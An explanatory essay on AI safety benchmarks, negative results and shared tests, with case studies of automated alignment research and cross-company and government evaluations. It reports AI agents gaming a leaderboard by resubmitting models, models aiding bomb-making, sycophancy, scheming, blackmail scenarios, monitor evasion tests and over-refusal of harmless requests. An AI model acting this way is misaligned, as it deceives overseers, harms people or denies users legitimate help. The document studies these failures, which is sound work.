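# Shared AI safety benchmarks and the publication of negative results

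## What safety benchmarks test and how results reach the public

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems or methods. A typical benchmark for language models (the systems behind chatbots) contains a few hundred requests that a model should refuse, such as a request to write a phishing email, and the score is the share of requests the model helps with. Sizes vary a lot. SimpleSafety has 100 items, HarmBench 400 and SafetyBench 11,435, according to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

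A safety method is a technique for making a model safer or revealing whether it is safe, such as a training procedure, a filter on the model's answers or a tool for inspecting its internal workings. The people who propose a method usually choose and run its first tests themselves, so outsiders have trouble telling which methods work. Researchers have suggested two remedies. One is to use shared benchmarks, which anyone, or every member of a group, can run under the same rules. The other is to publish negative results, meaning sound evidence against an expected claim, such as the claim that a new method beats the old one.

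### One method, from idea to claim

Suppose a researcher wants a chat model to give fewer harmful answers. Developers already train such models on examples of refusals. Her idea is to add a short explanation of the harm to each example, in the hope that the model learns the reason along with the refusal. (This is a made-up method, with made-up numbers.)

She needs a model she can retrain, so she picks one that anyone can download. Her findings will apply to that model but may not apply to any other.

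She then needs a baseline for her version, meaning the simpler or established method that a new one must beat. A model with no refusal training would be too easy to beat, since almost any refusal training would improve on it. The fair baseline is the same model with ordinary refusal training, using the same number of examples and settings chosen with as much care.

She tests the method on a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests. The benchmark should be a held-out test, meaning that developers cannot see its items while they build or tune a method. If she tries twelve wordings of her explanations and keeps whichever scores best on those 400 requests, she has fitted the method to the test, and the score will overstate how well it does on new requests. She can avoid that by developing on other prompts. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is harder to avoid.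 It raises the model's score without improving its behaviour. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Rigor and Reality* that a public benchmark may end up in training data, after which it no longer works as a held-out test. In her experiment, contamination could also hide a real difference between the methods, because if the original model has already memorised how to respond to the test requests, both versions will refuse them.

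She then has to decide which answers are harmful. There are 800, 400 from each version, so she uses an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's output. The grader's mistakes can favour one version. Her method produces refusals that include explanations. If the grader counts any explanation of harm as a refusal, even when the instructions follow two paragraphs later, it would make her method look safer than it is without changing the baseline's score.

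In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four benchmarks for agents (models that use tools and act over many steps). On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 was both the grader and one of the models being tested, which they warn could have biased its score. On another, a panel of four models did the grading, and each grader's verdicts on models from its own family were excluded.

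The scoring rule also needs to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued, 24 leave this out and report only safety.

### Whether the difference is real

She runs the test. The baseline version gives harmful answers to 80 of the 400 requests (20%) and hers to 60 (15%). A quarter fewer sounds good, but luck in the choice of requests could produce a gap like that. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would bounce around from one sample of requests to another, is

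$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{400} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from just below zero to a little over ten points. Her data fit a method that does nothing, and they fit a method that halves the rate of harmful answers. This is an inconclusive result, one too imprecise to tell whether the claim holds. It would be a mistake to report it as a negative result.

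Her test had low statistical power from the start. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true rates are 20% and 15%, a test with 400 requests has a power of about 46%, and one with 100 requests has about 15%. She would need roughly 900 requests to reach the 80% that researchers conventionally aim for. These figures treat the two sets of answers as independent. Because both versions answer the same requests, comparing them request by request would usually give somewhat more power. Adding requests would not reduce the random variation from the training run itself. Retraining with the examples in a different order will change the score, so she should train several copies of each version.

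Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that most AI experiments need no human volunteers, which makes large samples easier to get than in psychology or medicine, but that many publication venues give no guidance on sample size. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. These intervals can be wide. With 50 harmful tasks per model, Li, Fung and colleagues put GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe behaviour at 4%, with an interval from 1% to 13%.

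The opposite error is a false positive, an apparent effect where none exists. By convention, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive, split evenly between apparent improvements and harms. A method with no effect therefore has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement on one test. If researchers run it on ten independent tests and report only the best result, that chance rises to about 22%.

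The researcher must then decide whether to publish. A clear improvement would be enough for a paper. If the result is unclear or a clear failure, she would spend weeks writing a paper that reviewers may reject and few people will cite, so she may well move on to the next idea. Publication bias is the tendency for favourable results to be written up and published more often than unfavourable ones. If she doesn't share her result, the next person with the same idea will start without knowing what she found.

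### Models, methods and measuring tools

Her experiment compares safety methods on the same model. Most safety benchmarks instead give different models the same test, which produces a ranking of the models but does not show which method made any of them safer.

A safety ranking combines the effects of safety training and other differences between models in one number. In another invented example, model A gives harmful answers to 6% of requests and model B to 14%. Without their safety training, the same models gave harmful answers to 8% and 40%. A's training removed 2 percentage points and B's removed 26, so a developer choosing a method to copy has more reason to look at B's first. A's lead came from something else, perhaps cleaner training data or an inability to do the harmful tasks. Real models differ in all of these ways at once.

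*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to publish safety scores from both before and after safeguards are added. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and seldom found both. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards in place. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, without reporting how the finished models did. OpenAI had published both scores for its o1 model. Practice may have changed since then, but the argument for reporting both scores does not depend on those models. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that reporting both can be difficult, because a developer may train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same step, in which case no "before" version exists unless someone builds it on purpose. Even the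 two scores together show only the combined effect of all the safeguards. To isolate the effect of one method, someone has to run the model with and without it and keep everything else the same.

Benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues measured agreement across their four benchmarks with a statistic called Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. They got 0.10, which chance alone would easily produce. Grok 4.20 ranked as the least safe model on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, and the safest on AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the material that an agent reads. Both tests could still be sound, since they cover different risks. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another of the four benchmarks, cover the same risk and still agreed poorly. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini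 3.1 Pro followed essentially every hidden instruction on AgentDojo and none of the 50 on InjecAgent. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them.

A benchmark can also compare measuring tools, such as automated graders or monitors that watch for dangerous behaviour. The test items are cases whose correct verdicts people have already settled, and the score shows how often the tool's verdicts match. R-Judge, for instance, tests whether language models can identify the risky cases among 569 records of agents at work. GPT-4o scored 74.4%, while most other models did little better than guessing. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) sets out what a good scoring tool should do when no settled verdicts are available. The tool's scores should reflect a difference in safety that researchers already know about, depend mainly on the tested model and little on the grader,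 and hold steady across repeated runs. A bad tool does more damage than a bad method because its errors affect every comparison that relies on it.

### Who produces safety results, and where they go

Safety results come from companies, government institutes, universities and non-profit groups. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the research literature, gathered papers from organisations including Anthropic, Meta, the government-run UK AI Security Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. Companies publish less than universities but get more attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 3,578 papers on generative AI from its academic group between 2020 and March 2025, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. After adjusting for topic, it found that a company paper's chance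 of being among the most-cited 1% rose from 1–2% to as much as 9%.

Many results appear as conference papers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and classed 2,182 as safety research. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. But much of the work circulates before passing peer review, or without any review. By Li, Fung and colleagues' count, only one of six benchmarks for agents that escape human control had passed peer review by early 2026.

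Companies also publish system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the developer trained and tested it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice, and adds that developers leave much of what they learn from internal tests undisclosed. Other results appear on company blogs or on forums such as LessWrong, where AI safety researchers post drafts, arguments and small experiments. The outlets also differ in what they require. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a web post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), attributes the uneven disclosure to the different positions and interests of developers, outside evaluators, governments and independent researchers.

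Some safety results are never published. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they based their own safety decisions on internal tests, user logs and feedback, not on published benchmarks. One developer had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anybody used it. Five interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are. The LessWrong post *on closed door ai safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its author is confident that these companies keep some safety research to themselves but is much less sure why, and suspects the main reasons are lack of time and the small size of many findings.

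### The argument for shared tests and published failures

The case for the two remedies has five premises:

1. Researchers test their methods separately, on tests and baselines of their own choosing, and this prevents anyone from comparing the methods.
2. A shared test permits the comparison.
3. When a method fails, researchers often do not report it.
4. Unreported failures mislead other people about what works, and waste the effort of those who try the same thing again.
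5. Better incentives would bring the failures out.

If all five hold, a field with shared tests and reported failures should agree sooner on which methods work.

Examples of separate testing are easy to find. GuardAgent, a system that checks what another agent is about to do, came with two benchmarks of its own and scored above 98% on the healthcare one. That may be a good result, but it doesn't show whether GuardAgent is better than a rival system tested on a different benchmark.

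A shared benchmark makes useful comparisons possible but does not guarantee them. People can run the same test and still disagree about its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. To show which training procedure to use, a test must also vary the procedure. Twenty organisations could run one benchmark on twenty finished models under identical rules and learn almost nothing about that choice.

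Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams write that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, which leaves policymakers with an incomplete picture. They argue that it would help to use larger samples, fund workshops that welcome failures, and preregister studies, which means publishing a dated record of a study's question and analysis before the results are known. Their evidence comes mostly from economics, cancer biology and psychology, and they do not count how many negative results in AI go unpublished. The premise that negative results in AI safety are underreported therefore rests partly on analogy with those fields.

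Whether better incentives would lead researchers to publish more negative results depends on why they withhold them. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum proposal, would link preregistration to a venue that accepts negative and neutral results, ideally with guaranteed publication whatever the outcome. That could well persuade a researcher who has left an inconclusive result unpublished mainly because nobody rewards her for writing it up, but it would do little for an employee whose company has not cleared the result for release.

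## How a shared test helps researchers agree on which methods work

The standard way to compare methods under equal conditions comes from speech recognition. In the 1980s the US agencies that funded the field began giving every research team the same task. Mark Liberman, a language-technology researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this the common task method. The organiser publishes training data for every team, defines the task and the scoring rule, and keeps separate test data hidden. A scorer with no entry of its own then runs each team's system on the hidden data and publishes the scores.

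### From speech recognition to ImageNet

In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that researchers were admiring theories that did not produce good translations. Funding collapsed for decades. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, returned to speech and language research around 1986, it required formal tests, and the US standards institute NIST came to prepare the hidden data and do the scoring. According to Liberman, the tests were a precaution against fraud, but they also helped teams understand each other's results quickly and made it easier for newcomers to join. Error rates fell year after year, mostly through many small improvements.

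*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) traces the use of shared tests in face recognition, protein structure prediction and image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and programs in its yearly contest had to name what each photograph showed. After a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, industrial laboratories switched to neural networks, and nearly the whole field later did the same.

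Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, credits the speed of such changes to the combination of shared data, shared code and competition on a common score. Some DARPA contests let teams keep their code secret, so the losers learned who had won without necessarily learning how. Similarly, if a company tops a safety benchmark with a filter it doesn't describe, other developers learn that a better filter exists but can't adopt it. Donoho's historical evidence can't separate the effect of common tests from that of the money and computing power that went into the same fields.

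A common task can rank methods as well as finished systems. Donoho describes Benchopt, a project whose entries are algorithms for solving optimisation problems. Everyone works from the same standard problems and reference code, and the score measures how quickly or accurately each algorithm solves the problems.

### Two laboratories and a common test

Suppose two laboratories want to know which of two training methods, A or B, makes a chat model give fewer harmful answers. (The methods and numbers are invented.) Some harmful requests are plain, and others are disguised, for instance as a scene in a play. After training with A, the model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones. With B, the rates are 6% and 10%. Neither laboratory knows these rates. Each writes a test from the requests it already has, which are mostly plain, and reports one overall figure. Later,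 both run a shared test with equal numbers of plain and disguised requests.

| Test | Disguised requests | Harmful answers with A | Harmful answers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1's own | 5% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Laboratory 2's own | 10% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Common test | 50% | 16% | 8% |

B outperforms A by a factor of two on the common test, but A outperforms B on both laboratories' own tests. A reader who saw those two separate tests agree would have some reason to believe them.

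An even split is no more correct than the other two mixtures. The advantage of the common test is that both laboratories can examine the same answers. They find that 15 out of every 16 of A's failures are on disguised requests, and from there they can work out when each method is the better choice. If a share $p$ of harmful requests are disguised, the two methods do equally well when

$$2(1-p) + 30p = 6(1-p) + 10p$$

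which gives $p = 1/6$. B is better wherever more than one harmful request in six is disguised. The laboratories may still disagree about how often real attackers disguise their requests, but they can look for the answer in records of real use. Their disagreement about methods has become a smaller disagreement about attackers.

The laboratory whose method scored lower also has fewer grounds to object, because it accepted the rules before it saw the scores, somebody else did the scoring, and anyone who doubts the result can run the test again. When a third laboratory proposes method C, it has to show that C beats B on the same test, so researchers don't have to start the comparison over with every paper.

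### What a fair comparison requires

For a fair comparison, two methods must start from the same model and have the same computing time and number of attempts. Suppose a laboratory makes 20 versions of a method, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each on 200 prompts. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will typically show a failure rate of about 6%. An equally good rival with only one attempt would typically look much worse.

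Baselines need to be tuned as carefully as the methods they are compared with. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites a study of image classifiers in which an ordinary baseline beat several specialised methods after researchers properly tuned three of its settings.

A test also needs enough items. Suppose two methods are each tested on 200 prompts, and the first fails on 20 (10%) and the second on 16 (8%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the first method to about 8 points in favour of the second, so the result doesn't show which method is better. Comparing them prompt by prompt wouldn't settle it either. Even if the first method also fails on all 16 prompts that defeat the second, only four prompts separate them, and if the methods were equally good, all four would favour the same one by chance one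 time in eight. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 3,200 prompts per method.

That is a serious problem for a field that hopes to advance by small steps, as speech recognition did. Having more laboratories run the same small test does not solve it. If ten laboratories use the same 200 prompts, an unlucky choice of prompts skews all ten results in the same direction, and the laboratories may agree on the wrong method.

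### Whether repeated use spoils a test

Each published score reveals a little about the hidden test items. A team that submits 100 versions and keeps the best has tuned its system on the hidden data without seeing any of it. In theory, this can ruin a test quickly. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a mathematical result about someone who deliberately exploits the score from each attempt. After $i$ attempts on a test of $N$ items, that person can obtain a spurious gain proportional to $\sqrt{i/N}$. For 100 attempts, the square root is 0.1 on a test of 10,000 items and 0.7 on a test of 200, so small tests are much more vulnerable to this kind of tuning.

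Researchers once thought that people were widely fitting their systems to shared tests. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-analysis contests. Entrants could submit repeatedly to one test before a final round on unused data, and the final scores often showed that they had fitted their systems to the first test.

Larger studies found less damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of smaller pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning systems on the old tests for almost a decade. The order of the systems barely changed on the new tests, although accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%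 on the new ImageNet test but stayed in 64th place, while the leader on the old test moved to third.

Tuning to the old test probably doesn't explain the fall in scores. If it did, later systems should have lost the most, because they had more opportunity to fit that test, but they tended to lose less. On ImageNet, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. The ranking stayed much the same, but a small change in how people selected pictures moved every score by several points, which is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a real-world failure rate.

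In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and other researchers examined about 100 Kaggle contests using fresh test data held by the organisers. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much scores rise when researchers choose a model's settings on the test itself. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of settings at a time, and chose the best combination using either separate data or the test. Choosing on the test inflated scores, but in their main results the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 pairings of a model design with a benchmark. Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned the same way, but a model tuned on the test gained an unfair advantage over one tuned on separate data.

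These results apply only partly to safety benchmarks. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many categories makes a test harder to overfit. Safety items usually have only two possible verdicts, harmful or not, so safety benchmarks may be easier to overfit. Fregonara and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this concern. Selecting on the test set gained nothing in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, but in only 13% of runs on a language task with two possible answers and far fewer items.

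Training a model on the test items distorts results much more than tuning it on the test scores. When Fregonara and colleagues deliberately trained models on test items, every model design scored between 98.9% and 100%. The main reason to hide the items is therefore to keep them out of training data. None of the studies that found little harm in reusing a test covers a language model trained on test items from the web. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets in reserve, so that after each round the organisers can release the used set for tuning and replace it with another.

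### Ten safety failures under common rules

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares safety methods in a way that meets many of these conditions. The work came from Anthropic and its fellows programme, with one co-author at UC Berkeley. Most of the competitors were AI agents. Five agents at a time, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the research literature, proposed training methods and wrote code to test them. They worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours.

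The agents tried to fix ten failures, each in a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Every method for a given failure started from the same model and had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model.

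A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test items, of which there were about 200 per benchmark on average. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

One hallucination benchmark started at 0.577, so a method that raised it to 0.789 would close half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark, so an agent could not win by ignoring the hardest one. For three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would be 53%.

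Chen and colleagues used two more checks to guard against higher scores that didn't reflect real improvement. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. They also held out one benchmark for each failure and gave the agents no feedback on it.

The leading method beat the untreated model on this held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat the untreated model in nearly all comparisons under Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns. When agents tuned their methods on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which supports using several tests for each failure.

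An untreated model is a weak baseline, so Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

This does not show that the agents are better researchers. The people had one attempt each and no feedback, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck pushes it upwards. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and decline to call it a direct comparison. Both sides had equal training time, but the contest used the benchmarks on which the agents had been tuning. The scoring was also harsh on single attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the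 capability check and scored above zero. A fairer version would let people revise their ideas and score both sides on the held-out benchmark.

Each capability test had only 200 to 300 items, so it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of the gain in safety may have come with a loss of usefulness, but the test was too small to confirm this.

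Sampling error also gave the agents a way to cheat. Automated monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one such resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as the best was flagged.

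Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can already measure. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest researchers. Anthropic also ran the whole exercise. Its models proposed the methods, approved the code and graded the Petri audits, so a blind spot they share could affect every stage. The code and benchmarks are public, so another laboratory could repeat the work with different models as agents and judges. Well-known tests that involve several organisations, such as the AILuminate benchmark and the exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, compare finished systems rather than methods.

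The study also gives a small example of how agreement forms. The agents posted every result and its code to a shared forum, and could see a leaderboard. On jailbreaks and on a failure called concealing uncertainty, they first trained models to imitate good answers, then switched to training on pairs of better and worse answers once that scored higher. In a separate trial on sycophancy, agents with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap and agents without it closed 17.1%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

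### Whether a common test narrows a young field too early

AI safety is a young field, and its researchers still disagree about what to measure. A common test could draw them towards whatever scores well and away from ideas that need longer to develop. Donoho admires such contests but also remarks on their "narrowness of focus". He thinks AlexNet's victory in 2012 directed a huge investment to one technology. He argues that more explainable and much cheaper designs could have matched AlexNet's result, and that researchers might have gone on to improve them if somebody had entered one.

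Donoho's argument establishes that winning a common test shows only that a method beat the other entries, not how it compares with methods nobody entered. Safety researchers would therefore be wrong to treat a leaderboard as a list of everything worth trying. But if researchers test their methods separately, there is no agreed way to show that a promising but unfashionable method works, and people may follow reputation instead.

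Chen and colleagues' agents converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used training on pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the published literature the agents had read, so the narrowing began before any scores came in. They also ran two agents under a rule that accepted only methods a language model classified as novel. The resulting methods did as well as or better than the usual ones on the scored benchmarks. Under the Petri audits, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. This is weak evidence because there was only one agent per failure, but it suggests that organisers can ask for variety without necessarily giving up performance.

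The objection is strongest for failures that nobody can yet define well enough to score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot be used when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A common test for such a failure would fix a definition before anyone had reason to trust it. For jailbreaks or sycophancy, where several benchmarks exist and many groups already claim improvements, waiting to adopt a common test would mostly prolong the confusion. Funders can support common tests for those failures and still pay for work that no benchmark can score.

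## What is gained when several organisations run the same tests

Several organisations can run the same test to see whether the score depends on who runs it. Government institutes have mostly taken this approach, in a series of joint tests. An organisation can also run its own test on another's model to see how the model handles questions its developer did not choose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead has one outside body test everyone's models.

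| | OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | Government joint tests | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test | Each company, mostly for its own use | Mostly outside researchers, whose public benchmarks the institutes adapted and translated | MLCommons |
| Who ran it | Each company, on both companies' models | A few institutes in each exercise | MLCommons, for official grades |
| Who saw the items | The company running the test; some items were already public | All the participating institutes; most items were already public | Developers can see practice prompts but not the official ones |
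| Who could publish | Both companies, after exchanging results | The institutes, jointly; the later reports hide which model got which score | MLCommons, for official grades |

### OpenAI and Anthropic exchange tests

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results in late August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in its own report (OpenAI, 2025). Each company ran its tests through the other's developer API, and each relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the other's tests. The results therefore apply to the models and not to ChatGPT or the Claude apps, which have further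 protections.

Anthropic's largest test used an AI auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. The auditor played the user and made up the setting, including files, colleagues and tools. It worked from 250 short scenario descriptions and held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns (16 from each side) and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, nearly always with no indication of which model it was grading.

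Long conversations can expose failures that a single question would miss. When a simulated user described delusional beliefs, the models usually began by disagreeing and suggesting that the user seek help. If the user ignored this for a few turns, the models often became encouraging.

Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their standing instructions encouraged them to comply, they gave simulated users detailed help with bombs, drugs and attacks on sporting events, often at the first request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. On most measures o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, but it refused harmless requests more often. It did so in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even two tests from the same company could give different results for the same model. A second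 Anthropic auditor, which chose its own lines of attack and ran 50 times on each model, did not find o3 any better than the Claude models at resisting misuse.

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did as well as o3 or slightly better at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, so they made few false statements but also gave few answers. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios that tempt a model to scheme, for instance by breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. Over 100 runs of each, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least.

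### Why the exchange did not produce a ranking

Both companies warned against treating these results as an exact comparison, partly because of the automated graders. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The automated grader scored the Claude models below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader. It recognised blunt refusals but often marked answers as failures when they declined by steering the user elsewhere, as the Claude models did more often.

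In one case, a landlord who despised children, old people and disabled people asked what to tell them instead of the truth. Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a summary of the Fair Housing Act. The grader scored this reply as a successful jailbreak. A company that only tests models that refuse bluntly might not discover this fault in its grader.

The choice of prompts was another problem. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. Suppose that two models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, and that their failures are unrelated. If testers attack the first model and keep only the prompts that make it fail, the first model will fail on every prompt in the resulting test and the second on 10% of them, although the two are equally safe. The gap is smaller in real tests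 because models share many weaknesses and developers fix some of the failures they find.

OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's good score on this test was to be expected for that reason. It had also developed nearly all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, yet the two companies' models did about equally well on them. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around known failings of Claude. It had to alter them for o3 and o4-mini, so those two models' results are not comparable with the rest.

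Neither company could test the other's models as well as its own. Anthropic's auditor described tools in ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated tool interface. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues blamed on their own set-up. They also could not run tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because their software did not support it. On SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that difference to how well the models could use tools in this set-up, not to a special talent for evading oversight.

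OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have confirmed more than they discovered by testing each other's models. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. But it gained tests in areas it had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing, and a competitor's finding that o3 did well is better evidence than OpenAI's own. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its tools.

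Both companies called the exchange a pilot. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. Anthropic has since published tests of OpenAI's newer models, but as part of a separate project in which one team tested models from six developers.

### Three institutes get different scores from one model

A network of publicly funded institutes runs the joint government tests. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

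The first exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the clearest case of several organisations running the same test on the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Two of their benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The institutes chose these two to learn about the process of joint testing. Neither is very informative about safety, and many models already scored close to the maximum.

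On GSM8K, Singapore's institute first recorded 89.9% correct, while the UK's had 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to their limits on answer length and to the programs that extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so the test set-up had caused more than 60% of the errors it first recorded. A confidence interval would not have revealed this, because it measures chance variation in the sample, not mistakes in the code. Singapore would have had little reason to look for a fault if it had been testing alone.

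The difference in SQuAD2.0 scores came instead from how the institutes prompted the model. On a scale that rewards overlap with the correct answer, the model scored 82.7 in the US test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The US institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two used basic instructions. No institute had made a mistake; the US score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the other two are closer to what it does with ordinary prompts. If the institutes had used these methods on three different models, readers could easily have mistaken the 9-point gap for a difference between the models.

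To prevent such confusion, the institutes discussed preregistering experiments and agreeing in advance on how to report negative results.

### Safety tests in ten languages

The second exercise tested safeguards in English and nine other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts per language, 400 of them from AILuminate. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable. The average acceptable rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report does not disclose which model got which score.

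Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English. Jailbreaks were the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

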